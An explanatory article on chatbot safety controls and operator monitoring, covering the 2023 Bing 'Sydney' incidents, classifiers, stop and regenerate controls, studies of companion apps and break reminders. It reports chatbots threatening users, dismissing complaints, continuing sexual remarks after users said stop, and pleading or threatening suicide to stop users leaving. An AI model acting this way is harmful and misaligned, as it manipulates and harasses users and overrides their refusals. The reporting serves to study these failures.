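# Safety controls for chatbot users, and how operators monitor conversations for harm

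## What the controls and the monitoring are for

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions, write and edit, and will discuss almost anything. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a chatbot as a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. Either kind may produce replies that frighten or harm the user. The user may also be in danger, or be a danger to somebody else.

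With user controls, users can stop a reply, leave the chat, rate or report what the chatbot wrote, and, on some services, allow a relative to receive an alert. The company that runs the service, called the operator, can see the traffic of all its users and scans conversations for signs of harm.

### How a chat service works

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the safety work on its search chatbot, describes the steps from question to answer, which are much the same in every chatbot. The user types a message, or prompt. The service combines the prompt with the recent conversation, some search results and a set of standing instructions from the operator. Microsoft called these instructions the metaprompt, and most companies call them the system prompt.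 The model writes a reply based on all of this text, and the app displays it. The operator also stores the conversation. Bing's users could view, export and delete their stored history on a privacy page.

The cycle repeats with the next message, and the bundle now includes the latest reply. A hostile reply therefore becomes part of the input for the next one, and a chat that has gone wrong can stay that way until someone clears the history.

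Protection is possible at four points in this process. Before release, the operator trains the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. Anthropic, for instance, worked with the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine on how its models should respond to talk of self-harm (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). During the chat, filters check the user's prompt and the model's reply. A filter in Bing could withhold a reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search, and Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. Once a reply is on the screen, the user can act on it. Afterwards, the operator can look for patterns across chats and accounts, then warn or ban users or fix the model.

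User controls and after-the-fact monitoring exist because training and filters sometimes fail. Filtering and monitoring overlap, since the same detection software often does both. Anthropic's runs during the conversation, and what it finds can also lead to an investigation of the account. Filters have advanced since Bing. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists monitors that read a model's internal activity, rather than its finished text, to help interrupt a reply that breaks the rules.

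### Misbehaviour, misuse and crisis

Different people can notice different kinds of problems in a chat, and the single label "harm" obscures this.

Misbehaviour is harmful conduct by the chatbot itself, such as threats, sexual harassment or encouragement of a delusion. The user is usually the victim and the only witness, and has good reason to leave or complain. But when the chatbot encourages a delusion, a user who believes what it writes may be delighted and press thumbs up. To fix misbehaviour, the operator has to change the model, its instructions or its filters.

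Misuse means using the chatbot to hurt someone or to break the rules. A person who gets the chatbot's help with this has no reason to press a stop button or fill in a report form, so the operator has to find the case itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is mostly about misuse for violence. OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or a chat, trained staff read it in context, and the company may then ban the user and try to stop them from opening new accounts. If the staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, which is called a referral.

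A user in crisis, such as someone at risk of suicide, may have broken no rule, so punishment makes no sense, and a ban could cut off someone who was asking for help. OpenAI says it aims in these cases to calm the situation and direct the person to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also send the parent a safety notification that the child may be in danger, without giving the parent access to the chats. The user still has the usual controls but may be too distressed to use them.

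The categories overlap in practice. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, the model needs to be fixed and the user needs help. A monitoring system that flags only users who break the rules would miss both problems.

### The Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chat feature that ran on an OpenAI model. Chats had no length limit at first (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Within days, testers were publishing hostile replies from the chatbot, some of them under the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the feature. The AI Incident Database has collected several of these posts. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published the chatbot's instructions on Twitter, posted a reply from it that read "My rules are more important than not harming you."

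The best-known chat took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with the chatbot for two hours. Roose's column about it also ran in The Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). After about an hour, the chatbot began to declare its love and claim that Roose was unhappily married. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help with buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice, then declared its love again. Roose had set out to test the chatbot's limits and had asked it to describe the dark desires of its "shadow self", so this was not an ordinary use of a search engine.

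Roose mentions that he could have closed the browser window or cleared the log, but he was curious and did neither. Either would have ended the episode at once, and clearing the log would also have removed the text that was shaping the replies. Bing users could do this by clicking a broom icon beside the text box. Changing the subject did not work because a request typed into the chat is more text for the same model that is misbehaving, whereas the broom icon works whatever the model writes.

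One of Microsoft's filters did remove a reply during the chat, about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, but only after it had appeared on the screen. A generic error message replaced it. The philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording of a threat that disappeared in the same way. When a filter removes a message this late, the user has already read it and, without a screenshot or a recording, has little evidence of it.

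Microsoft could see how long people's chats were and limit them for everyone, which no user could do. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two reasons: a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model tends to pick up the tone of the person writing to it. On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat announced a cap of 5 turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and its reply. The same post reported that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

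The cap cut off long chats for everyone because of what Microsoft described as a handful of cases. Many users asked for longer chats back, and the limits soon changed.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | none | none |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also added a counter that showed users how many turns they had used, and a setting for the tone of the replies, from "Precise" to "Creative". The June limit is twice the length at which the company had first seen trouble, so by then it must have been relying on other changes or accepting some risk. It had made other changes, and Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, noted that questions about the chatbot's feelings, or about Sydney, now brought a polite refusal to continue. Microsoft announced the cap without any count of hostile replies,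 so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from shorter chats.

### How Microsoft found out

Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* reported that the caps came days after news reports about the chatbot's answers. In its review of the first week, Microsoft thanked the people who were blogging about their experiences. In its next post on the limits, *The new Bing and Edge*, the company said internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab."

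That may be true of the lab, but Microsoft had also tried the chatbot on the public. It had been testing earlier versions in India since late 2020, and on 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, described the same kind of behaviour on the company's support forum. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that this was useless and added, "You cannot report me to anyone." *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) reproduces another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot dismissed all feedback. Nobody outside Microsoft could confirm that the replies were genuine, though Mollman thought they closely resembled what Roose and others saw three months later.

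The user's complaint was public and specific, and it came more than two months before the release, but it did not stop the launch. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) found that the customer service representative who answered on the forum did not understand what the posts were about and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". After the launch Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team had apparently missed some cases. *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (The Star, 2023) reports instead that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models because of complaints like these. Both accounts could be right if one team read the forum and another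 did not.

Ratings did not help, because a few alarming chats barely change an average over everything people rate. In the first week, 71% of the ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs up. Microsoft reported this as good news, which it probably was for search. Operators have since begun to publicise some such failures themselves. OpenAI has published a framework for investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six initial reports.

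### Four terms for automatic detection

Chatbots handle too much text for people to review it all. Anthropic's systems, for example, have to process trillions of tokens, or word fragments. Operators therefore use classifiers for the first check. A classifier is a model that scores a message, chat or account for some category of risk. Anthropic compares its classifiers to an email spam filter.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 chats contain a real threat. The base rate, the share of all chats that contain the harm being looked for, is 1%. A classifier marks 20 of the 1,000 chats, and staff read them and find that 8 contain a threat. The other 12 are false positives, harmless chats that the system marked as harmful. Precision is the share of marked chats that are truly harmful, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The classifier has also missed 2 threats. Staff have read 12 harmless private conversations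 to find the 8 threats, and the share of marked chats that are harmless usually rises as the harm gets rarer.

Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how much a test can differ from real use. The company built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic notes that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in real traffic. In real chats, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises flagged chats and analyses them together, classed these chats as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still works well, but gives no precision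 figure for live traffic.

### One conversation or all of them

Users and operators each have knowledge and abilities that the other lacks. A user knows whether a threat was part of a game, can leave immediately, and doesn't have to let anyone else read the conversation. But the user sees only one conversation, so Gupta could not tell whether the replies were a fluke and could not help the next person who got them.

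The operator has access to every conversation and can change the service for everyone, but its software or staff must examine private conversations to learn what happens in them. Operators are under pressure to monitor more of this material. OpenAI argues that some risks become clear only over time, because a message that seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long chat or across several. A system that detects such patterns has to keep and connect more of what a person has written. To limit the intrusion, OpenAI restricts what its reviewers can see, and Anthropic sorts chats into broad topics so that its staff can study groups instead of individuals. Anthropic's approach can be combined with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

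Microsoft largely avoided this problem in the Bing case because it could count turns without reading conversations, and the users who received the worst replies published them voluntarily. Someone planning an attack will not publish their conversations, and someone thinking about suicide may not tell anyone.

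## How a user can stop a chatbot or leave it

Users of Bing's chatbot had a single broom icon for clearing a conversation. Most chatbots now offer several ways to stop a conversation, which differ in how much of the earlier text can still affect the next reply.

### What each control changes

The stop button appears while the model is writing and ends only that reply, which is why OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT list stopping a reply, regenerating it and starting a new chat as separate steps. The words already on the screen usually stay. The chat product Omnifact, for example, marks the unfinished message with a note that the response was stopped. In most designs, the unfinished reply goes back to the model with the user's next message.

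Regenerating asks the model for a different reply to the same message. The model picks its words partly at random, so a user hoping for a gentler reply may get a better or worse one. One of the 20 long-term users of AI companions interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) described pressing retry after a refusal until the request went through on the fifth attempt. If the user regenerates an older reply, the messages after it may no longer make sense. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a guide for interface designers, has the system remove them all.

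Editing an earlier message starts a new branch of the conversation from that point. The model no longer receives what came after the original message, although the service may keep it. According to Optimizely's *Manage a conversation in Opal Chat*, the manual for a business chatbot, the user can return to the original wording and its first reply at any time. How far back a user can edit depends on the service. The website AI Productivity reports that ChatGPT now allows edits only to the latest message. If so, a user can no longer edit out a problem that began several turns ago.

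A new chat starts without the earlier messages, but many chatbots now have a memory that can carry information over from them. ChatGPT can use relevant information from past conversations, and it also keeps "saved memories", which are stored separately and remain after the user deletes the chats they came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete both the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. An easier way to get a clean start is a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" setting, which neither uses old memories nor creates new ones, although OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

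On a companion app, the user can also delete or block the character, which ends the relationship as well as the conversation. Closing the chat may not be enough, because some companions send messages unprompted. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another woman logged back in to Replika several years after saying goodbye to her companion. Her chat history was still there, and the companion wrote that it had missed her. Removing an app from a phone does not normally delete the user's account.

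### A role-play that keeps going wrong

Suppose a user is writing a detective story with a chatbot, which plays a witness. The story goes well until the witness follows the detective home. In the next reply he is inside her house, and in the one after that he starts to describe watching her sleep. The user finds this upsetting, presses stop halfway through the reply, and types that the detective drives to the police station.

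The model now receives the description of the witness, two complete replies about stalking, half of a third, and the new line about the police station. The stop button interrupted the third reply as intended, but the chatbot is still writing a story about a stalker and will probably have the witness waiting in the car park.

Regenerating the third reply would leave the first two in place. If the service allows it, the user could edit the message before the first reply, which would remove all three replies from the model's input. Starting a new chat would also remove them. But the theme could return in the new chat if the character's description includes the words "obsessed with the detective", or if the service has saved a memory that this user enjoys dark stories. The user would then have to rewrite the description, delete the memory or stop using the character.

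Users often can't tell at the start of a chat that they will need these controls. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,300 companion scenarios, with another model playing a user who pushed for harmful behaviour. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations contained an unsafe reply, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the first reply was harmless. The higher rate in longer conversations doesn't prove that one bad reply leads to the next, since a longer chat gives the model more chances to fail. If every turn carried an independent 9.8% risk, about half of the seven-turn conversations would have contained an unsafe reply.

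### Typing "stop"

Unlike pressing the stop button, typing "stop" only gives the model more text, as Roose's attempt to change the subject did. Models have generally learned to comply with such requests, but in a role-play they may mistake the word for dialogue, and a few turns later it is one line among many. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was role-playing a dinner with her AI companion when it began making sexual remarks. She told it to stop and shut up, and it apologised but then started again.

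The largest collection of such complaints comes from Drexel University. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) gathered 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, posted from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to keep the negative ones, which left 35,105. A language model then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The researchers read these and rejected 240, so the model's precision was 77%. Two researchers developed 13 codes for what the remaining 800 reviews described, tested their agreement on samples, and sorted the reviews by code.

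In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users described sexual behaviour that continued after they objected. Some had written "no" or "stop" several times. Another 85 reviews (10.6%) said a safety measure had failed, such as a downvote, a command to stop or a relationship setting. Replika let users choose their relationship with the chatbot, and one reviewer had picked "brother" to prevent flirting, but the chatbot still flirted. Some of these users had paid for the relationship setting.

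These percentages are shares of harassment complaints, and the study cannot show what share of Replika's users had their refusals ignored. Unhappy users may be more likely to write reviews, but many never do. Nearly 40% of the 800 reviews were too vague to classify, and the researchers checked only the reviews the language model had selected, so they may have missed others. Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. Still, the study is good evidence that typed refusals and settings failed repeatedly over several years.

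Eom and colleagues interviewed a user whose Nomi.AI companion developed a sexual fetish unprompted. The user tried the company's support and every trick they could find on Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Replika had more success than its users in curbing harassment when it restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, after critical press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority. Namvarpour and colleagues found that harassment complaints fell significantly afterwards.

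### Saying goodbye

Many people end a chat with an AI companion by saying they have to go, as they would with a person. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

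In five of the six companion apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to a user's goodbye were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellbeing, had none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others expressed hurt, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion described holding the user back or refused to let them leave.

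The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

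| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

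All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly one, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The reply that promised one more thing made people curious. The more forceful replies made them angry, and some stayed to argue. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which participants kept writing. About three quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, some reassuring the chatbot as they left.

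The effects were large compared with the friendly farewell but small in absolute terms, since even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half. The participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so some may not have minded staying. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" line worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not seem to need a long acquaintance, although no participant in these experiments had been talking to the same companion for a year.

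### Whether a company will let its users go

Users can close a companion app at any time, and most do so without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations from three chatbots and found a goodbye in 23% of those on Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those on the other two. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, appearing in more than half of the longest ones. An app that answers goodbyes with pleas to stay therefore directs them mostly at its heaviest users.

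The companies have a financial reason to keep people using their chatbots, since longer use helps them earn more from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Sometimes the link between use and payment is direct. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that would block her during arguments, so that she had to win it back. Arguing quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. In 93 of the 800 Replika reviews, users complained that the chatbot had started a romantic or sexual conversation and then shown them an offer for a paid subscription.

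It is harder to show that the business model causes the pleading. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time of the test, fits the idea, but it is only one app. Chai carries advertising, yet it had the lowest rate of the other five. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether designers asked for these replies or whether they emerged from training. Human conversations used as training data include many examples of people begging each other to stay. If a company then trains a model to keep users talking, the model may plead more often without anyone having written an instruction to do so.

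Judging by the figures on users' wish to quit, the market would probably correct the problem only in part. Neediness and threats put people off, so a company that cares about its reputation should want to remove them. The promise of one more thing kept people longest and did not make them any keener to quit, so the company loses nothing by leaving it in. Someone who stays another minute out of curiosity may not notice the tactic.

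### The cost of leaving

For an attached user, deciding to leave may be harder than pressing the button. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the reply scared her enough that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. The woman who said goodbye to her Replika began to wonder whether she should keep the app. A man who wanted to leave Kindroid kept going back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

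Guilt is a common theme in accounts of leaving a companion chatbot. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), users on a Replika forum have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or letting the account go idle, and some companions make this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. The experiment with Jessie found no effect of guilt on how long people stayed, but its participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, so it is weak evidence about someone leaving a companion after two years.

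Users can also grieve when the company makes the decision. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees described a change of model as their companion "being ripped out of my arms." *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of posts in five Reddit communities for companion users, found that people's reactions depended partly on who they thought had caused the loss and whether they believed it was final. It also found that no major platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

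*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* points to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s, as an example of how to make leaving easier. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, so the owner could stop playing without letting the pet die. A companion app could offer a similar ending. Letting users keep a copy of their data could also help, because they would lose less by leaving. Some of the less attached users in Eom and colleagues' study said they could move to another service if something went wrong, especially if they could take their chat history or the companion's description with them.

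### What a dependable stop control would need

To be dependable, a stop control has to work outside the model. The app should end the reply and, if the user wants, end the conversation and stop any notifications. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "foolproof" safeword, a word agreed in advance that immediately ends an unwanted interaction. This could help someone during a role-play, but only if the app detects the word before it reaches the model. If the model has to interpret the safeword, it can fail just as "stop" did.

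The control should also let the user stop earlier text from shaping the replies. In the detective story, the user needed an option to go back to before the witness followed the detective home, and to keep everything after that point out of the model's input and memory. The app shouldn't necessarily erase those messages, since a user who wants to complain will need them as evidence. Branching already makes this possible, because it keeps the messages available to the user but not to the model.

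Users should be able to leave a chatbot without penalty. Someone who ends a chat with one character should not lose the rest of their account or use up free or paid messages by doing so. They should also be able to cancel a subscription without contacting support, and to download the conversation before leaving.

Finally, the companion should not plead with the user to stay. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, but a company could also replace the model's final reply with a short, fixed confirmation. If the conversation suggests that the user may be in danger, the confirmation could include a crisis line without delaying the exit. The company would lose whatever extra time users now spend because of the pleas, and some companies may not give that up unless the law requires it.

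## Break reminders, time limits and chats that the system ends

Someone absorbed in a conversation, or frightened by it, may not think to end it. Operators therefore interrupt some chats themselves, using measures that range from showing a pop-up the user can dismiss with a tap to pausing the account.

### Reminders and time limits

ChatGPT began showing break reminders on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said they would appear during "long sessions" but did not specify a number of minutes or messages. The sample pop-up asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which is labelled as a way to end the chat. Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* noted that users would have to tap through the pop-up to continue.

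OpenAI decides when its break reminder appears. On YouTube, viewers turn the reminder on and choose how often they see it, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*. They can dismiss it as easily as OpenAI's, but they have at least decided beforehand how long they should watch without a break.

Another kind of notice tells users that they are talking to an AI. Some states, including New York and California, want operators to repeat it periodically. The operator sets the schedule because the notice is meant for people who would not ask for it. Users can keep chatting after it appears. In ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, reminders may suggest a break and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch, found that the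 chatbot still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person. An occasional notice is unlikely to counteract replies that keep suggesting the chatbot is a person.

Quiet hours are stricter because the user cannot dismiss them. They are off by default, and a parent with a linked account sets the times when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager cannot change these times but can unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent.

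Quiet hours do not limit total use. A teenager who has to stop at 10 p.m. can still chat from 4 p.m. until then. A daily limit would prevent this. Microsoft put one on Bing, although it counted turns rather than minutes and users could neither set nor dismiss it. Some daily limits have a commercial purpose. The companion app user who ran out of free messages while arguing with her chatbot could pay for more.

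### Time spent and harm

Reminders and limits are based on the assumption that long use is a sign of trouble. The best-known evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

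The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life). Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day did worse on all four measures, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. The table gives the regression coefficients, where a positive number means a higher final score.

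| Outcome | Scale | More daily time | Engaging voice instead of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

The advantages of voice faded as daily use rose. Participants' earlier scores strongly predicted their final ones. Most people showed little dependence early on, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on the five-point scale.

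The trial cannot show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and people who were having a bad month may have used the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall. Participants were light users who averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about the very long sessions that break reminders are meant for. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, studied ordinary use of the service and found the same link between heavy use and signs of dependence, but that link is also only a correlation.

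Based on the trial, OpenAI's safety researchers nevertheless suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation from November 2025. The researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. The sceptics had a point about the study, but a pop-up is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tested whether reminders help by showing them to a random half of its users.

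A later experiment did control whether people used AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, a small effect. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent no less time working, though their general mood did not change. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

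This is better evidence that using AI can make people slightly lonelier, even when, as here, they use it mostly for practical tasks. But it does not support using time as a warning sign. People who reported more daily use did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, also found that session length was a poorer guide to dependence than how often people turned to a chatbot and how their use changed over time. A reminder that appears only in long sessions will miss someone who opens the app forty times a day for two minutes at a time.

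Some research has found no such problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for three weeks, and found that the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives. In a survey four weeks later, 40 of 65 people in the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 14 of 65 in the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot. But people who seek out a companion may become more attached than those who are assigned one.

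None of these experiments tested a reminder, and few if any published ones have, so it is unclear whether the pop-up shortens sessions or users just dismiss it and continue. The OpenAI and MIT trial provides limited evidence about reminders within the chatbot's replies. On average, 23% of ChatGPT's text messages mentioned the value of human connection, a higher share than in either voice group, yet the text users ended up more dependent. The difference may have other causes, but the frequent encouragement did not eliminate dependence.

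### "I am not human"

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and information, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot is not a person could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument in two parts. First, people who deliberately seek out a chatbot already know what it is, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Second, reminders may deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, since someone who turned to a chatbot because nobody else would listen is reminded that nobody is listening there either.

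In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. A reminder that the chatbot is not part of the human world may not break the attachment for someone who thinks this way. One case cannot show how common this is, and the paper makes an argument without testing it. The researchers want experiments on how to word and time the reminders.

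People who favour the notices can reply that users may know a chatbot is not a person without keeping it in mind. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Claypool (2023) argues that the danger lies in human-like design. On that view, a notice corrects an impression that the product creates. Some users do seem to lose sight of what they are talking to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the heaviest users' conversations sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found posts by people who worried that chatbots were becoming "too real" and who took changes to the service as signs of a deepening relationship. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who believed that ChatGPT shared their emotions were more dependent on it, though the belief could be a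 cause or a result of the dependence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that a reminder may do less harm in a less emotional conversation, and their objection is strongest for notices that appear on a timer, regardless of what the user has just written. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, recommends warm replies that fit the situation and are honest about the chatbot not being human. Such replies seem better than a fixed notice, but they depend on the chatbot recognising when a user is lonely or in distress. An operator that uses separate software to choose the moment has to analyse more of what people write about their feelings.

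### Chats that Claude can end

On 15 August 2025, Anthropic gave its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) says this is for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed, or if the user explicitly asks it to.

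Anthropic's main reason for letting Claude end chats was the model's possible welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. But in tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users pursued them. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations where it could. Anthropic considered this ability a precaution with little downside in case the distress is real.

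When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send any more messages in it, but can start a new one immediately. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue on a new branch, so a long conversation is not lost. This makes it easy to recover when Claude ends a chat by mistake, but it also means the feature does little to stop a determined abuser. The feature is apparently hard to trigger, too. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude kept chatting when the reporter tried to trigger it.

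As an exception, Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or somebody else. Such a user may well be abusive, so Claude has to stay in some conversations that it could otherwise end.

### ChatGPT and fixation on violence

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to close a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on doing somebody serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said the safeguards would start to roll out within weeks.

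OpenAI's policy is meant to prevent violence, so it covers some of the people whom Anthropic tells Claude not to cut off. Anthropic's exception applies to imminent danger, whereas OpenAI's policy covers fixation, which may last for months without leading to an attack. But a person can be both fixated and close to acting, and OpenAI has not said what threshold it uses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a close reading of the announcement, found no definition of the warning signs and no count of closed chats or paused accounts.

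Having to start a new chat could stop the chatbot from reinforcing the user's fixation. Even in the new chat, though, if recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will still be more cautious with information that could be misused.

Many people write about violence without intending any. OpenAI noted in April 2026 that users discuss it in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts. If the system ends a novelist's chat by mistake, the novelist loses some time and perhaps some work, but can try again. Wrongly pausing an account is more serious, especially for someone who relies on it for their job.

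### Cutting off someone in distress

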